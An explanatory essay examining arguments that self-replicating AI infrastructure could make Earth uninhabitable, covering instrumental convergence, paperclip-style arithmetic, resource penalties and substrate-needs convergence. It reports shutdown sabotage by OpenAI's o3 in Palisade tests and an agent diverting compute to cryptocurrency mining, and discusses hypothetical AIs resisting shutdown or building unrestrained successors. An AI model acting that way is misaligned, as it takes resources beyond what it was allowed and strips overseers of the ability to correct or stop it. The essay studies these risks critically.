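# Could self-replicating AI infrastructure make the Earth uninhabitable?

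## What is the claimed route from AI growth to an uninhabitable Earth?

Some writers on AI risk argue that AI systems could make the Earth uninhabitable as an unintended side effect of their growth. These systems need computers and electricity, which depend on mines, chip factories and power plants that people now build and operate. If AI systems came to build and copy this infrastructure themselves, and did so for long enough, the construction and energy use could take up the land, pollute the air or heat the planet until people could no longer live on it.

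The claim that AI could make the Earth uninhabitable requires only that people could no longer survive here, which would happen long before the last microbe died. People need harvests, breathable air and temperatures at which the body can cool itself. Calculations of planetary heating often use a much more extreme threshold. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a surface temperature of 100 °C, the boiling point of water.

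### The five steps

The claim is a chain, and any of its links can fail:

1. AI systems seek more computing power, or competition pushes them towards it.
2. They can copy themselves onto other computers.
3. They can build the hardware they run on and the power plants that feed it.
4. The growth continues until it damages the conditions for life.
5. Nobody stops it.

A system "seeks" computing power if its behaviour keeps steering towards more of it, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. One family of arguments starts from an AI with a goal. More computers and more energy help with almost any large task, so a capable system might never stop building, a failure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named infrastructure profusion. Another family needs no such goal, because where many systems compete, the ones that expand crowd out the ones that do not. In its most radical version, substrate-needs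 convergence, this selection would push self-sufficient machinery towards conditions that kill living things. Both arguments weaken if developers can build systems whose goals have a stopping point and if somebody can limit the competition.

Copying comes in two forms that are easily confused. In software self-replication, an AI system copies its program and its weights (the numbers, set in training, that hold what the model has learned) to another computer and runs there. This creates no new hardware, so the physical damage it can do is limited. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, counts about 120 gigawatts of capacity in the world's data centres, the buildings full of computers on which most AI runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Even if runaway copies took over all of these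 buildings and ran them at full capacity, they would use less than a hundredth of the energy that humanity already uses. Software copying matters because a system with copies in many places is harder to switch off. It may not be necessary for expansion, since companies routinely copy their own models onto new machines, but unauthorised copying would change who decides on the expansion.

Physical self-replication is a much larger demand, because it requires machines, mines, factories and power plants that together produce more of themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI joined to enough of this industry to maintain and expand itself with no human labour. Her test is whether, if a plague killed every human, the AI systems could keep the power plants running, repair what broke, mine quartz, turn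 it into silicon and etch the silicon into new chips. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra said such a system was more likely than not to arrive within ten years (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives. They disagree largely about robots. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots mostly lack good enough software, which AI progress would supply. Lee doubts the hardware too, arguing that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth its cost, however good its software.

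Growth on the scale of a planet then runs into thermal, ecological, economic and political limits. Reaching the thermal or ecological limit is itself the harm. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that waste heat would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. The ecological harm is the loss of land, air and living things. Economic and political limits could save people by halting growth before it got that far, because customers stop paying, investors stop lending, or governments refuse permits or cut the power.

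The steps in this chain are not independent, so multiplying their separate odds would not give a reliable estimate for the whole chain. Five steps at even odds, a made-up figure, would come to about 3%, but the outcome of one step can change the odds of another. Machinery that could run its own mines and power plants would no longer depend on workers who can strike or customers who can stop buying, so success at building would make it more likely that nobody stops it. Slow building could make that less likely, because fifty years of visible, clumsy progress would give governments fifty years to react.

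### What the claim is not about

Two other debates get confused with this one. The more familiar is about the energy and water that data centres use now. Communities object to new sites because of electricity prices, strained grids, cooling water and emissions, and these objections already slow some projects. These disputes are about cost and fairness in a system that people still own and operate. The quantities involved are also small on a planetary scale. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the emissions of the world's electricity sector. People can think present data centres are wasteful without taking the runaway scenario seriously, and vice versa.

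Efficiency gains alone are a weak reason to expect AI's energy use to stop growing. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025. People used AI more, and for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating a video, or letting a program carry out a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer.

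In another related scenario, an AI attacks people directly, for example with a pathogen or weapons, and the deaths are its goal or a means to it. In the infrastructure scenario, the AI doesn't target people, so a safety test that looked for hostile intent might find none in a system whose only fault was that it never stopped building. Both scenarios require the AI to be self-sufficient. Cotra points out that this seems necessary for any AI that would drive humanity fully extinct, since a system that killed the people who maintained its power supply would soon fail too. But an attack could come earlier, as soon as the AI had a small industrial base that worked without people, whereas death by side effect requires an industry large enough to alter a planet.

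### How large is "large enough"?

People who talk about runaway growth nearly always mean exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. A convenient measure of it is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. In Cotra's example, the number of robots doubles every year, from 1,000 in the first year to 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. If that continued, there would be 32,000 robots after five years, fewer than the number of cars a large plant builds in a few months. There would be about a million after ten years and about a billion after twenty.

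In symbols, a demand D that grows at a constant rate r follows

D(t) = D(0) × e^(rt),

and its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage. At 1% a year a quantity doubles in about 70 years, at 7% in about ten.

Counting the doublings between today's AI and a planetary problem is easier in a single unit, the terawatt (TW), which is a trillion watts. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the IEA. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 0.055 TW. Their capacity of 120 gigawatts, or 0.12 TW, is higher than this average because they seldom run at full load. The IEA's newest outlook, of November 2026, projects that they will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under existing policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's *Energy demand from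 AI* puts their 2024 use at 415 TWh, about 1.5% of world electricity consumption, which implies a world total of about 3.2 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith take all human energy use to be 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 174,000 TW, of which the planet reflects 30% and absorbs the remaining 122,000 TW, according to Energy Education's *Earth's energy flow*.

| Energy flow | Average rate (TW) | Multiple of data centres in 2025 | Doublings from data centres in 2025 |
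|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 1 | 0 |
| Data centres, 2030 (IEA projection) | 0.11 | 2 | 1 |
| All electricity use, 2024 | 3.2 | about 60 | about 6 |
| All human energy use | 20 | about 360 | 8.5 |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 122,000 | about 2.2 million | 21 |

The comparison includes sunlight because it is roughly the most that a solar-powered industry on the ground could collect. It is also the heat that the Earth already has to shed, so an industry that released extra heat equal to a noticeable fraction of it would warm the planet. The table's figure for all human energy use includes the fuel that power stations burn and partly waste, while the rows above it count only electricity. Correcting for this difference might raise the data-centre rows two- or threefold, which is one doubling or a little more.

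Data centres would have to grow by a factor of about two million, or 21 doublings, to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. People on the two sides of the argument tend to reason from different figures. The Earth looks completely safe when the growth is expressed as a multiple, but much less safe when it is expressed as doublings that might each take a year. At the 17% growth of 2025, data centres would double every 4.4 years and need about 93 years to reach that level. At one doubling a year they would need 21. The starting point hardly matters, because data centres a tenth of the size in 2025 would have needed only 3.3 more doublings. Their small share of the world's electricity, 1.5%, is therefore a weak argument against the scenario. The stronger objection is that they would have to keep doubling, some twenty times in a row, at an industrial scale that nobody has ever seen.

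Nachtrieb and Smith write the same relation as t = k/r, where k is the logarithm of the ratio of a ceiling to present demand. If the ceiling is all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, including the part it reflects, k is 9.1, so demand growing at 15% a year would reach it in about 61 years. There is some reason to doubt that figure, because 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres, but the calculation applies it from the first day to all human energy use, including heating and transport. If only data centres grew at that rate, they would take about 100 years to reach the ceiling, including 39 years to match present human energy use.

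Any such forecast depends mostly on the growth rate chosen, and the available rates differ widely. Total human energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, a doubling time of 32 years. The electricity use of data centres grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, a doubling time of about six years. In data centres that focus on AI, it grew by 50% in 2025, a rate that would double it in under two years. The capacity of 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA follows rose tenfold in 24 months to 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which means it doubled about every seven months. Narrower and newer categories grow faster, partly because they start from almost nothing and partly because they draw on chips, turbines and transformers from a much larger economy, which is growing far more slowly and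 already has shortages. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

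## Why would an AI with a goal keep building?

An AI with a goal would keep building if more computers, energy and materials always made success a little more likely, and if nothing in the goal counted against using them. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. This claim was developed for systems far more capable than any human, so it rests mostly on reasoning about how such a system would choose, and little on observation.

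### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, his example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot picks its actions by how much chess will follow, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), which would allow more chess. It has these reasons even though its designers never gave it the goal of surviving or owning anything. Omohundro was talking about systems that can consider any action in the world. Ordinary chess programs do none of this because they can consider only chess moves.

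Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to explain why an AI would choose so single-mindedly. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. An agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility for any utility function can waste resources for no gain. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore travels in circles, wasting time and energy. He expected that an AI able to rewrite its own program would look for such flaws and remove them, until it behaved as if it were maximising expected utility.

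The best-known example is in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Well-meaning programmers mistakenly make manufacturing paperclips the top goal of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. It converts the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies this as infrastructure profusion, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

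Bostrom argues that an AI would know what its programmers had meant, but its goal would still be the one they actually gave it. The summary gives this argument for the similar case of an AI told to make people smile. It is also a reply to the common objection that such a clever machine would know that nobody wanted it to keep building.

### Why a finite goal may not stop it

Bostrom argues that an AI would still have a reason not to stop if its programmers gave its goal an upper limit, such as ten paperclips or a million. Once the AI has apparently made its ten paperclips, making more certain that there really are ten will always serve the goal better than stopping.

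A million paperclips make the doubt easier to see. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. If p is its probability of having succeeded, then

expected utility = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The AI has finished production and is 99.9% certain of the count. A sensor may have failed, or a few of the clips may be defective. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. If it builds more sensors and computers and checks again, that might rise to 0.9995. Its utility function doesn't penalize building, so it builds to gain the extra 0.0005, and then faces the same choice with less doubt.

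How much the AI builds depends on how much certainty each addition of hardware provides. The table uses two assumptions, chosen purely for illustration: the AI starts with hardware equal to all the data centres of 2025, and each doubling of that hardware halves the remaining doubt. The table stops at 21 doublings, when the AI's power use would match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

| Doublings | Hardware, as a multiple of the start | Remaining chance of failure |
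|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1 in about 1 million |
| 21 | about 2.1 million | 1 in about 2.1 billion |

Each doubling halves the remaining chance of failure, so it raises the chance of success, p, by an amount equal to the chance of failure that is left. The last doubling would roughly double an industry already using half as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and would raise p by about one in two billion. A person would call that absurd, but an agent that cares only about p would have no basis for doing so, because p would still increase.

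The same arithmetic shows how fragile the conclusion is. The condition for taking another step is

Δp × V > C,

where Δp is the gain in probability, V the value of success and C everything that the step costs by the AI's own lights. It isn't enough for C to be small, because Δp shrinks towards zero and C has to stay below it all the way down. If every doubling carried a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the result, say through an accident or a fight with people who objected, the AI would stop after nine doublings. At 99.9% certainty it can gain at most 0.1 percentage points from all future building put together, so a 1% risk of losing everything would never be worth taking. An AI with a finite goal that it has nearly achieved is therefore extremely cautious, and it would expand across a planet only if it could do so at almost no risk to the goal. (People might themselves be a risk to the goal,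 if they could melt down the paperclips or switch the AI off before it had finished checking. Then the AI would have to compare the danger of leaving them alone with the danger of acting against them.)

An AI with a mathematical goal may need more computing power to reach it at all. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI that might convert all available mass into the most efficient possible computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Until the AI finds a proof, each addition of computing power could make success much more likely. After it has found a proof and checked it by machine, it is in the same position as the paperclip counter, though its remaining doubt may be even smaller.

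In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that an AI with many goals might find most of them easy to satisfy, as a diver's need for oxygen is, but that a single goal without a limit would keep it from ever being fully satisfied. They say the same of a goal that the AI is never sure it has achieved, or of something it wants to protect until the end of time. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could put more energy into making sure the car was red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

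They infer that complicated goals make endless building more likely, since each extra preference could be one that is never fully satisfied. This inference seems incomplete, because a complicated set of preferences is also more likely to include a reason to stop, such as a dislike of waste or regard for the people in the way. Whether the AI keeps building would depend on how strong these reasons are compared with a gain of one in two billion.

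### Factories that heat the Earth

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe what the building would do to the planet. Their book's imagined AI, Sable, ends up with fusion reactors and molecular machines. As Johnson (2026) retells the ending in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The oceans boil away as coolant, and eventually all of the planet's matter becomes factories, solar panels and computers. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list "Boiling the oceans as coolant" among the ending's technologies and call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible. They say the exact technologies are speculative, but they claim more firmly that a superintelligence would operate close to the physical limits, whatever those turn out to be.

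The explanation of this scenario gives no growth rate or energy budget, and the scenario is much more extreme than the argument needs. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would begin on Earth. They think its most straightforward course would be to extract the Earth's resources and leave it uninhabitable. An AI that cared at all about people might take a slower route, and a reply posted under *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

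Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has described a similar planet, but without the boiling. In a film the Guardian released in November 2023, he said it was "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres would cover "the entire surface of the earth", according to the transcript in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*. The interviews were filmed between 2016 and 2019, according to the Guardian's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Sutskever compared AI development to an avalanche but did not say how he had reached his estimate. *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a milder guess that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on a podcast, that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". These remarks show that the idea is familiar inside the industry, but they are not evidence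 that an AI would bring it about.

### Stopping rules and resource costs

The paperclip calculation suggests an easy fix, which is to build an AI that doesn't care about the last one in two billion. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually satisfice, which means they take the first option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. An AI could do the same and accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success.

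Stopping passes this test, but so does covering the planet with computers. *Unoptimised vs antioptimised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most satisficers have only a weak tendency to transform the world but are not penalised if they do. A safe design would have to score a plan that does little higher than an enormous one. Satisficing is an improvement because it removes the pressure to expand, but the AI might still carry out an enormous plan if that is the first it finds.

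Resource penalties go further. A comment under *Laziness in AI* proposes penalizing the AI for the energy its plan uses or the computation it spends on planning. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops the second idea. If thinking is penalized, the AI has to weigh the gain from a cleverer plan against the penalty for searching for it.

Such a penalty can be tiny and still work. Suppose the AI loses one millionth of the value of success for each unit of hardware it adds, where a unit is the amount it started with. Its fifth doubling adds 16 units, for a penalty of 0.000016 and a gain of 0.000031, so it goes ahead. The sixth would add 32 units, for a penalty of 0.000032 and a gain of only 0.000016, so it stops at 32 times its starting size. It would complete all 21 doublings only if the penalty per unit were less than half a quadrillionth of the value of success. An AI with an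 open-ended goal might never stop, because each new factory might produce paperclips worth more to it than the penalty.

*Lazy AI* proposes a stopping rule instead, under which the system earns its full reward only if it finishes the task and then goes dormant. Time limits would also help. If the paperclips only have to exist on Friday, a power plant that takes three years to build is useless. The reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter lists several ways to avoid infrastructure profusion, including short time horizons, risk-averse preferences and goals that take few resources to fulfil.

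Yudkowsky and Soares reply that laziness would not last. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they compare a lazy superintelligence to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. The superintelligence could build a second AI without the same limits, or alter itself, if that took the least effort. A penalty on resource use would therefore have to cover everything that happens because of the AI's actions, including what its servants use, which is much harder to measure than the AI's own electricity use.

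Developers could penalise an AI in thousands of practice problems for doing more than the task required. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this training would fail too, producing only "a surface patch" that would give way as the AI grew more capable and changed itself. Its main reason is that a planning system that steers the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that steers it only a little and builds nothing that steers harder. This may be right, but it is a prediction about what training would produce in systems that don't exist yet, and the paper presents it as one.

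The commercial argument for persistence is easier to check. Customers pay for an AI that persists with difficult work, and a company that sold one that gave up easily would lose business to its competitors. However, an AI can persist with a task and still have a limit on the resources it uses. Companies already set budgets for projects done by people, and customers who pay for the computing have good reason to want a limit too.

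### Systems that don't maximise anything

All of these repairs assume an AI that scores outcomes and picks among them. Bostrom limited his 2003 claims about stable goals to an AI with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and he noted that humans may have no top goal. Today's language models have no purpose written into their program. They acquire their behaviour in training, and people disagree about whether it amounts to pursuing a goal beyond the task at hand.

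The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group summary, objects that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of dominant males, which natural selection produced in one primate species, onto intelligence in general. This misses part of Omohundro's argument, since the chess robot needs no urge to dominate anybody. But Pinker is right that the goal has to come from somewhere. A system that answered a question and then had no preference about what happened next would have no reason to build a second power plant.

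*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it quite plausible that an AI's unintended goals would take few resources to satisfy. Its main candidate is an AI that seeks a high score in training for its own sake. In a version Omohundro discussed earlier, the chess robot's goal is to increase the number in its register of games won, so it can raise the number directly instead of playing chess. Whether that robot would need the planet depends on whether the number has a maximum. Reaching a maximum takes almost no resources, but a number that can always be larger needs ever more memory to hold it.

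### Does power-seeking follow from most goals?

Omohundro's theorem doesn't determine what an AI would want. Almost any consistent behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that sits still forever, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to sitting still and 0 to anything else. The theorem rules out circular preferences, such as those that would keep an agent travelling in a loop through Memphis and Chicago. Concluding that an AI would keep building power plants also requires assuming that most goals, or the goals AI systems are likely to have, are easier to achieve with more resources.

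Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, such as being switched off, and the right door leads to a corridor with three others. If the agent's goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, it will choose the right door in three cases out of four, because more outcomes lie that way. The theorems extend this to a large class of decision problems and show that, for most goals (in a precise sense of "most"), the best course keeps more options open.

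The dispute is over the word "most", because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random from all possible ones. They train for particular behaviour, and the resulting goals may be unusual, for better or worse. The theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly, which a trained system may not do. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to reach a weaker conclusion. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to make choices that leave them more options later, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He judged that his results give Bostrom's fears weak support at best.

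Keeping options open also requires far less than covering a planet. The agent at the doors goes right because it can't yet get what it wants. Once it has what it wants, it has no more use for options, unless more resources would always further its goal.

### What present models do

There is little evidence from actual systems, and little of it concerns resources. *Let It Flow*, a 2025 report by Alibaba researchers on a coding agent called ROME, says that during training the agent diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked for and the task didn't require. The agent was acquiring a resource, but this was a single incident during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward. It doesn't show that the agent had a plan for the money.

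Researchers have more directly tested another of Omohundro's drives, staying switched on. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that a shutdown would come partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The 79 runs fit Omohundro's account, since a model that is off can't finish the problems. The drop to 7 suggests that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions about which order had priority, though that doesn't explain the remaining 7 runs.

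Everyday experience is evidence against this, but only weak evidence about how an AI in charge of a factory would behave. Johnson, a technical writer who uses these systems for his work, has never seen Google's Gemini do anything he didn't ask for, and millions of users could probably say the same. But a model asked to edit a document has hardly any opportunity to gain from acquiring computers.

### What must be true of the AI

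The case for endless building requires the AI to have a goal that concerns the state of the world and outlasts any single task. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says Yudkowsky and Soares assume, with little defense, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If developers could build one that only answered questions honestly, the case would fail because that AI would lack such a goal.

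An AI also has reason to keep building only if more hardware keeps serving its goal. More sensors help if it still doubts that its sensors work. But if it is unsure what its developers meant by "paperclip", asking them may help more than filling the planet with computers.

For the AI to keep building, nothing else it cares about can outweigh the gain. This must be true of the resources its servants and successors use as well as its own. When the goal is nearly achieved, the limit on these other concerns is extremely strict, as the half a quadrillionth above indicates. The AI must also be powerful enough that expansion hardly endangers the goal, so a system that people could still switch off would have reason to hold back.

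A goal with no upper limit makes the conditions for continued building much easier to meet. An AI told to maximise a company's profit can justify another data centre because it may earn more, even if the AI has no doubt about its success so far. The finite paperclip order shows that a limit in the instructions may not be enough to stop the building, but people are more likely to give an AI an open-ended goal, since they already give companies goals of that kind.

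## Could competition produce the same growth if no AI sought it?

Competition could produce the same growth if machines that expand tend to outlast and outnumber machines that don't. The paperclip AI builds because building serves its goal. Under competition, the machinery might still spread even if every AI had a modest goal with a clear stopping point, because the systems that stopped would make up a shrinking share of it. One version of this argument borrows from evolutionary biology and concerns machines that copy themselves, and another concerns automated companies that trade with each other.

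### Substrate-needs convergence

The evolutionary version is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, developed the theory, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have tried to explain it to others who work on AI safety. *Substrate Needs Convergence* (Petillo, 2024) describes it as the theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually change AI towards expanding itself, and that AI will in the long run make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory concerns only self-sufficient AI, but its defenders think it holds even if that AI starts out with exactly the values its makers intended. They conclude that the only safe course is never to build self-sufficient AI.

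In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to five:

1. Self-sufficient machinery changes as it learns, repairs itself and replaces its parts, and nobody, including the AI, can foresee all the effects.
2. Some changed parts happen to act in ways that preserve and spread them, so they become more common.
3. Machines need temperatures, chemicals and materials that differ from those that living things need.
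4. No control system, however intelligent, can detect and correct every such change.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards what suits machines, until it kills people and eventually all other life.

Suppose an AI runs a thousand robot depots that maintain solar plants. A software update makes one depot order slightly more spare robots than it needs. When a neighbouring depot breaks down, this one uses its spare robots to take over the neighbour's plants and installs its own software there. After this happens many times, most depots over-order. The AI ends up with more robots, though it never planned to and no depot had growth as a goal.

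Ellen makes the same point in the discussion under his post *The Control Problem*. A critic had imagined robots deciding to turn the Earth into one big foundry. Ellen replied that nobody has to decide anything, just as small dinosaurs had no motive for turning the hair-like projections on their front legs into feathers. Landry's argument differs from instrumental convergence in that outside selection, rather than the AI's own reasoning, drives the growth, so giving the AI a perfectly safe goal would not be enough to prevent it.

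### Would the machines evolve?

Programs can evolve if they are copied imperfectly. In Tierra, an artificial-life experiment that the ecologist Thomas Ray began around 1990, short self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with one program, 80 instructions long. Soon there were parasites, 45 instructions long, that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. But Ray had built random errors into the system, and most engineers try to remove such errors.

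Critics of Landry's theory argue that an AI could copy itself so accurately that it would barely evolve. A checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of a file, reveals almost any accidental change, and the AI could delete every copy whose checksum was wrong. Redundancy helps too. If three computers each make an error with probability p, independently of each other, a majority vote among them fails with probability

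3p² − 2p³,

so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 3 in a million. The Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg, opens with the general principle that error-prone processes, once they are below a certain error threshold, can combine into a much more reliable one. The Future of Life Institute clip isn't a reply to Landry, but it suggests that AI might go through a similar jump in reliability.

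Landry's defenders accept that error checking works for bits, but doubt that it works for a system that learns, because such a system changes its own code on purpose. A checksum shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement, and no checksum exists for a mine or a chemical plant. This objection seems right, and self-sufficient machinery would surely vary. But selection also needs the variations to be passed on. If every depot gets its software from one central library, a depot that over-orders can't install its version of the software at other depots. Whether the machines evolve would therefore depend partly on the rules for copying, which designers can choose.

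A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objects that small errors don't have to compound, because people run complicated systems with very low failure rates and a more intelligent system could maintain more backups. A defender of the theory replies that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight after small lapses that somebody should have caught, even though two earlier crashes had already led to tighter control.

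Another commenter proposes 100 layers of defence, or 10,000 if necessary. If each layer independently misses one harmful change in ten, five layers together miss only 1 in 100,000. But if every layer misses the same one in 1,000 harmful changes, adding layers can't bring the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons, and layers that the same AI designed may well share its blind spots.

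### How long selection would take

One objection is that engineers can redesign a machine in months, while selection is slower because it depends on some variants outlasting others. Ellen replies that selection is more thorough. People invented the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself. Selection acts on every physical effect of a machine, including those no engineer thought about. However, this thoroughness matters little unless selection also has enough time.

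A simple model shows roughly how long over-ordering depots would take to become half of the total. Suppose one depot in a million over-orders at first, and the growth rate of such depots exceeds that of the others by s per year. After t years, the ratio of over-ordering depots to the rest has grown by a factor of e^(st), so they reach half of the total after about 13.8/s years.

| Growth advantage per year | Years to go from one in a million to half |
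|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,400 |
| 5% | about 280 |
| 10% | about 140 |
| 50% | about 28 |

In the thread under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one commenter assumes that the theory needs infinite time, and Landry replies that he means the next few hundred years or so. An advantage of 5% a year would fit that timescale, but he doesn't derive the timescale from a measured rate. Expansionist machines could also become a larger share of the industry without the industry growing. For example, depots that over-order could replace all the others while the number of solar plants stayed the same.

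Correction changes the result a great deal. If inspectors find and replace a fraction c of the over-ordering depots each year, those depots gain ground only if s is greater than c. Otherwise their share settles near

u / (c − s),

where u is the fraction of depots that newly begin to over-order each year. With u at one in a million, an advantage of 5% and inspectors who catch half of the offenders every year, about two depots in a million over-order, and the number stays there however long the system runs.

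The authors reply that some changes will escape the inspectors. For those, c is zero and the 280 years apply again. For the theory to hold, then, a change must keep spreading for centuries, harm life across the planet, and go either unnoticed or uncorrected the whole time. It could go unnoticed for a while, but it's hard to see how it could to the end. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for use in refrigerators and spray cans for over forty years when chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Petillo would add that people had every reason to act because, unlike machines, they need the ozone layer.

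Traits that selection favours don't always spread within a few generations. One commenter points out that evolution favours people who have more children, yet birth rates have fallen across much of the world.

### Do machines need a dead planet?

The claim that machines and living things are incompatible needs more argument than Petillo gives it. Petillo treats it as uncontroversial because factories make silicon wafers with temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But chip factories, like steel foundries, keep their heat and chemicals inside, and the finished computers run well in rooms where people work. Machines could survive on a dead planet because they can tolerate a much wider range of conditions than human bodies can, but they don't need one, because that range includes the conditions people like.

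Some changes to the planet would help the machines. For example, metal would corrode more slowly if the air contained less oxygen and water. But selection would be unlikely to produce a factory that removed oxygen from the atmosphere, because that factory would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Selection would favour factories that save money by releasing their heat and waste into the shared air. The theory needs only the weaker claim that machines can tolerate conditions that kill people, and so have no need of their own to clean up.

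This weaker claim has a precedent. The critic under *The Control Problem* compares machines to the oxygen-using life that is thought to have displaced most of an older ecosystem that couldn't tolerate oxygen. Microbes first released that oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis, without any aim of poisoning other life. But the change took far longer than a few hundred years, and microbes that can't live with oxygen still survive in mud and animal guts.

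The same critic thinks machines and living things might come to live in symbiosis, as different species have before. Ellen replies that we can infer little about how organic and artificial life would interact from partnerships among organic species. That's a fair warning, but it applies equally to Ellen's own example of the dinosaurs.

### Is control impossible?

Both sides in the threads agree that the crux is the claim that no control system could be good enough. Without that claim, the theory describes a maintenance problem. Petillo doesn't prove the claim, and he says the mathematics behind it is beyond him. A commenter who asked for a link to the proof was told that readers would first have to spend time on the premises.

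Landry does give a mathematical reason. He cites a result that, in the general case, no program can determine even approximately, and soon enough to matter, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. He argues that staying safe for people is such a property and that an AI counts as the general case because nobody can predict what it will learn.

This appears to rest on Rice's theorem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. It rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but an engineer can still use one that is right about some programs and rejects the rest, and build a safe machine from those that pass. For example, programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification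 says.

An AI that runs the world's mines would be much harder to verify than seL4. Nobody has written a specification for keeping the planet habitable for people, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network would meet one. Control may therefore be impossible in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible in principle. The theorem also can't support a prediction of disaster by itself, because being unable to tell what an arbitrary AI will do includes being unable to tell whether it will kill everyone. That prediction has to rest on the argument about selection.

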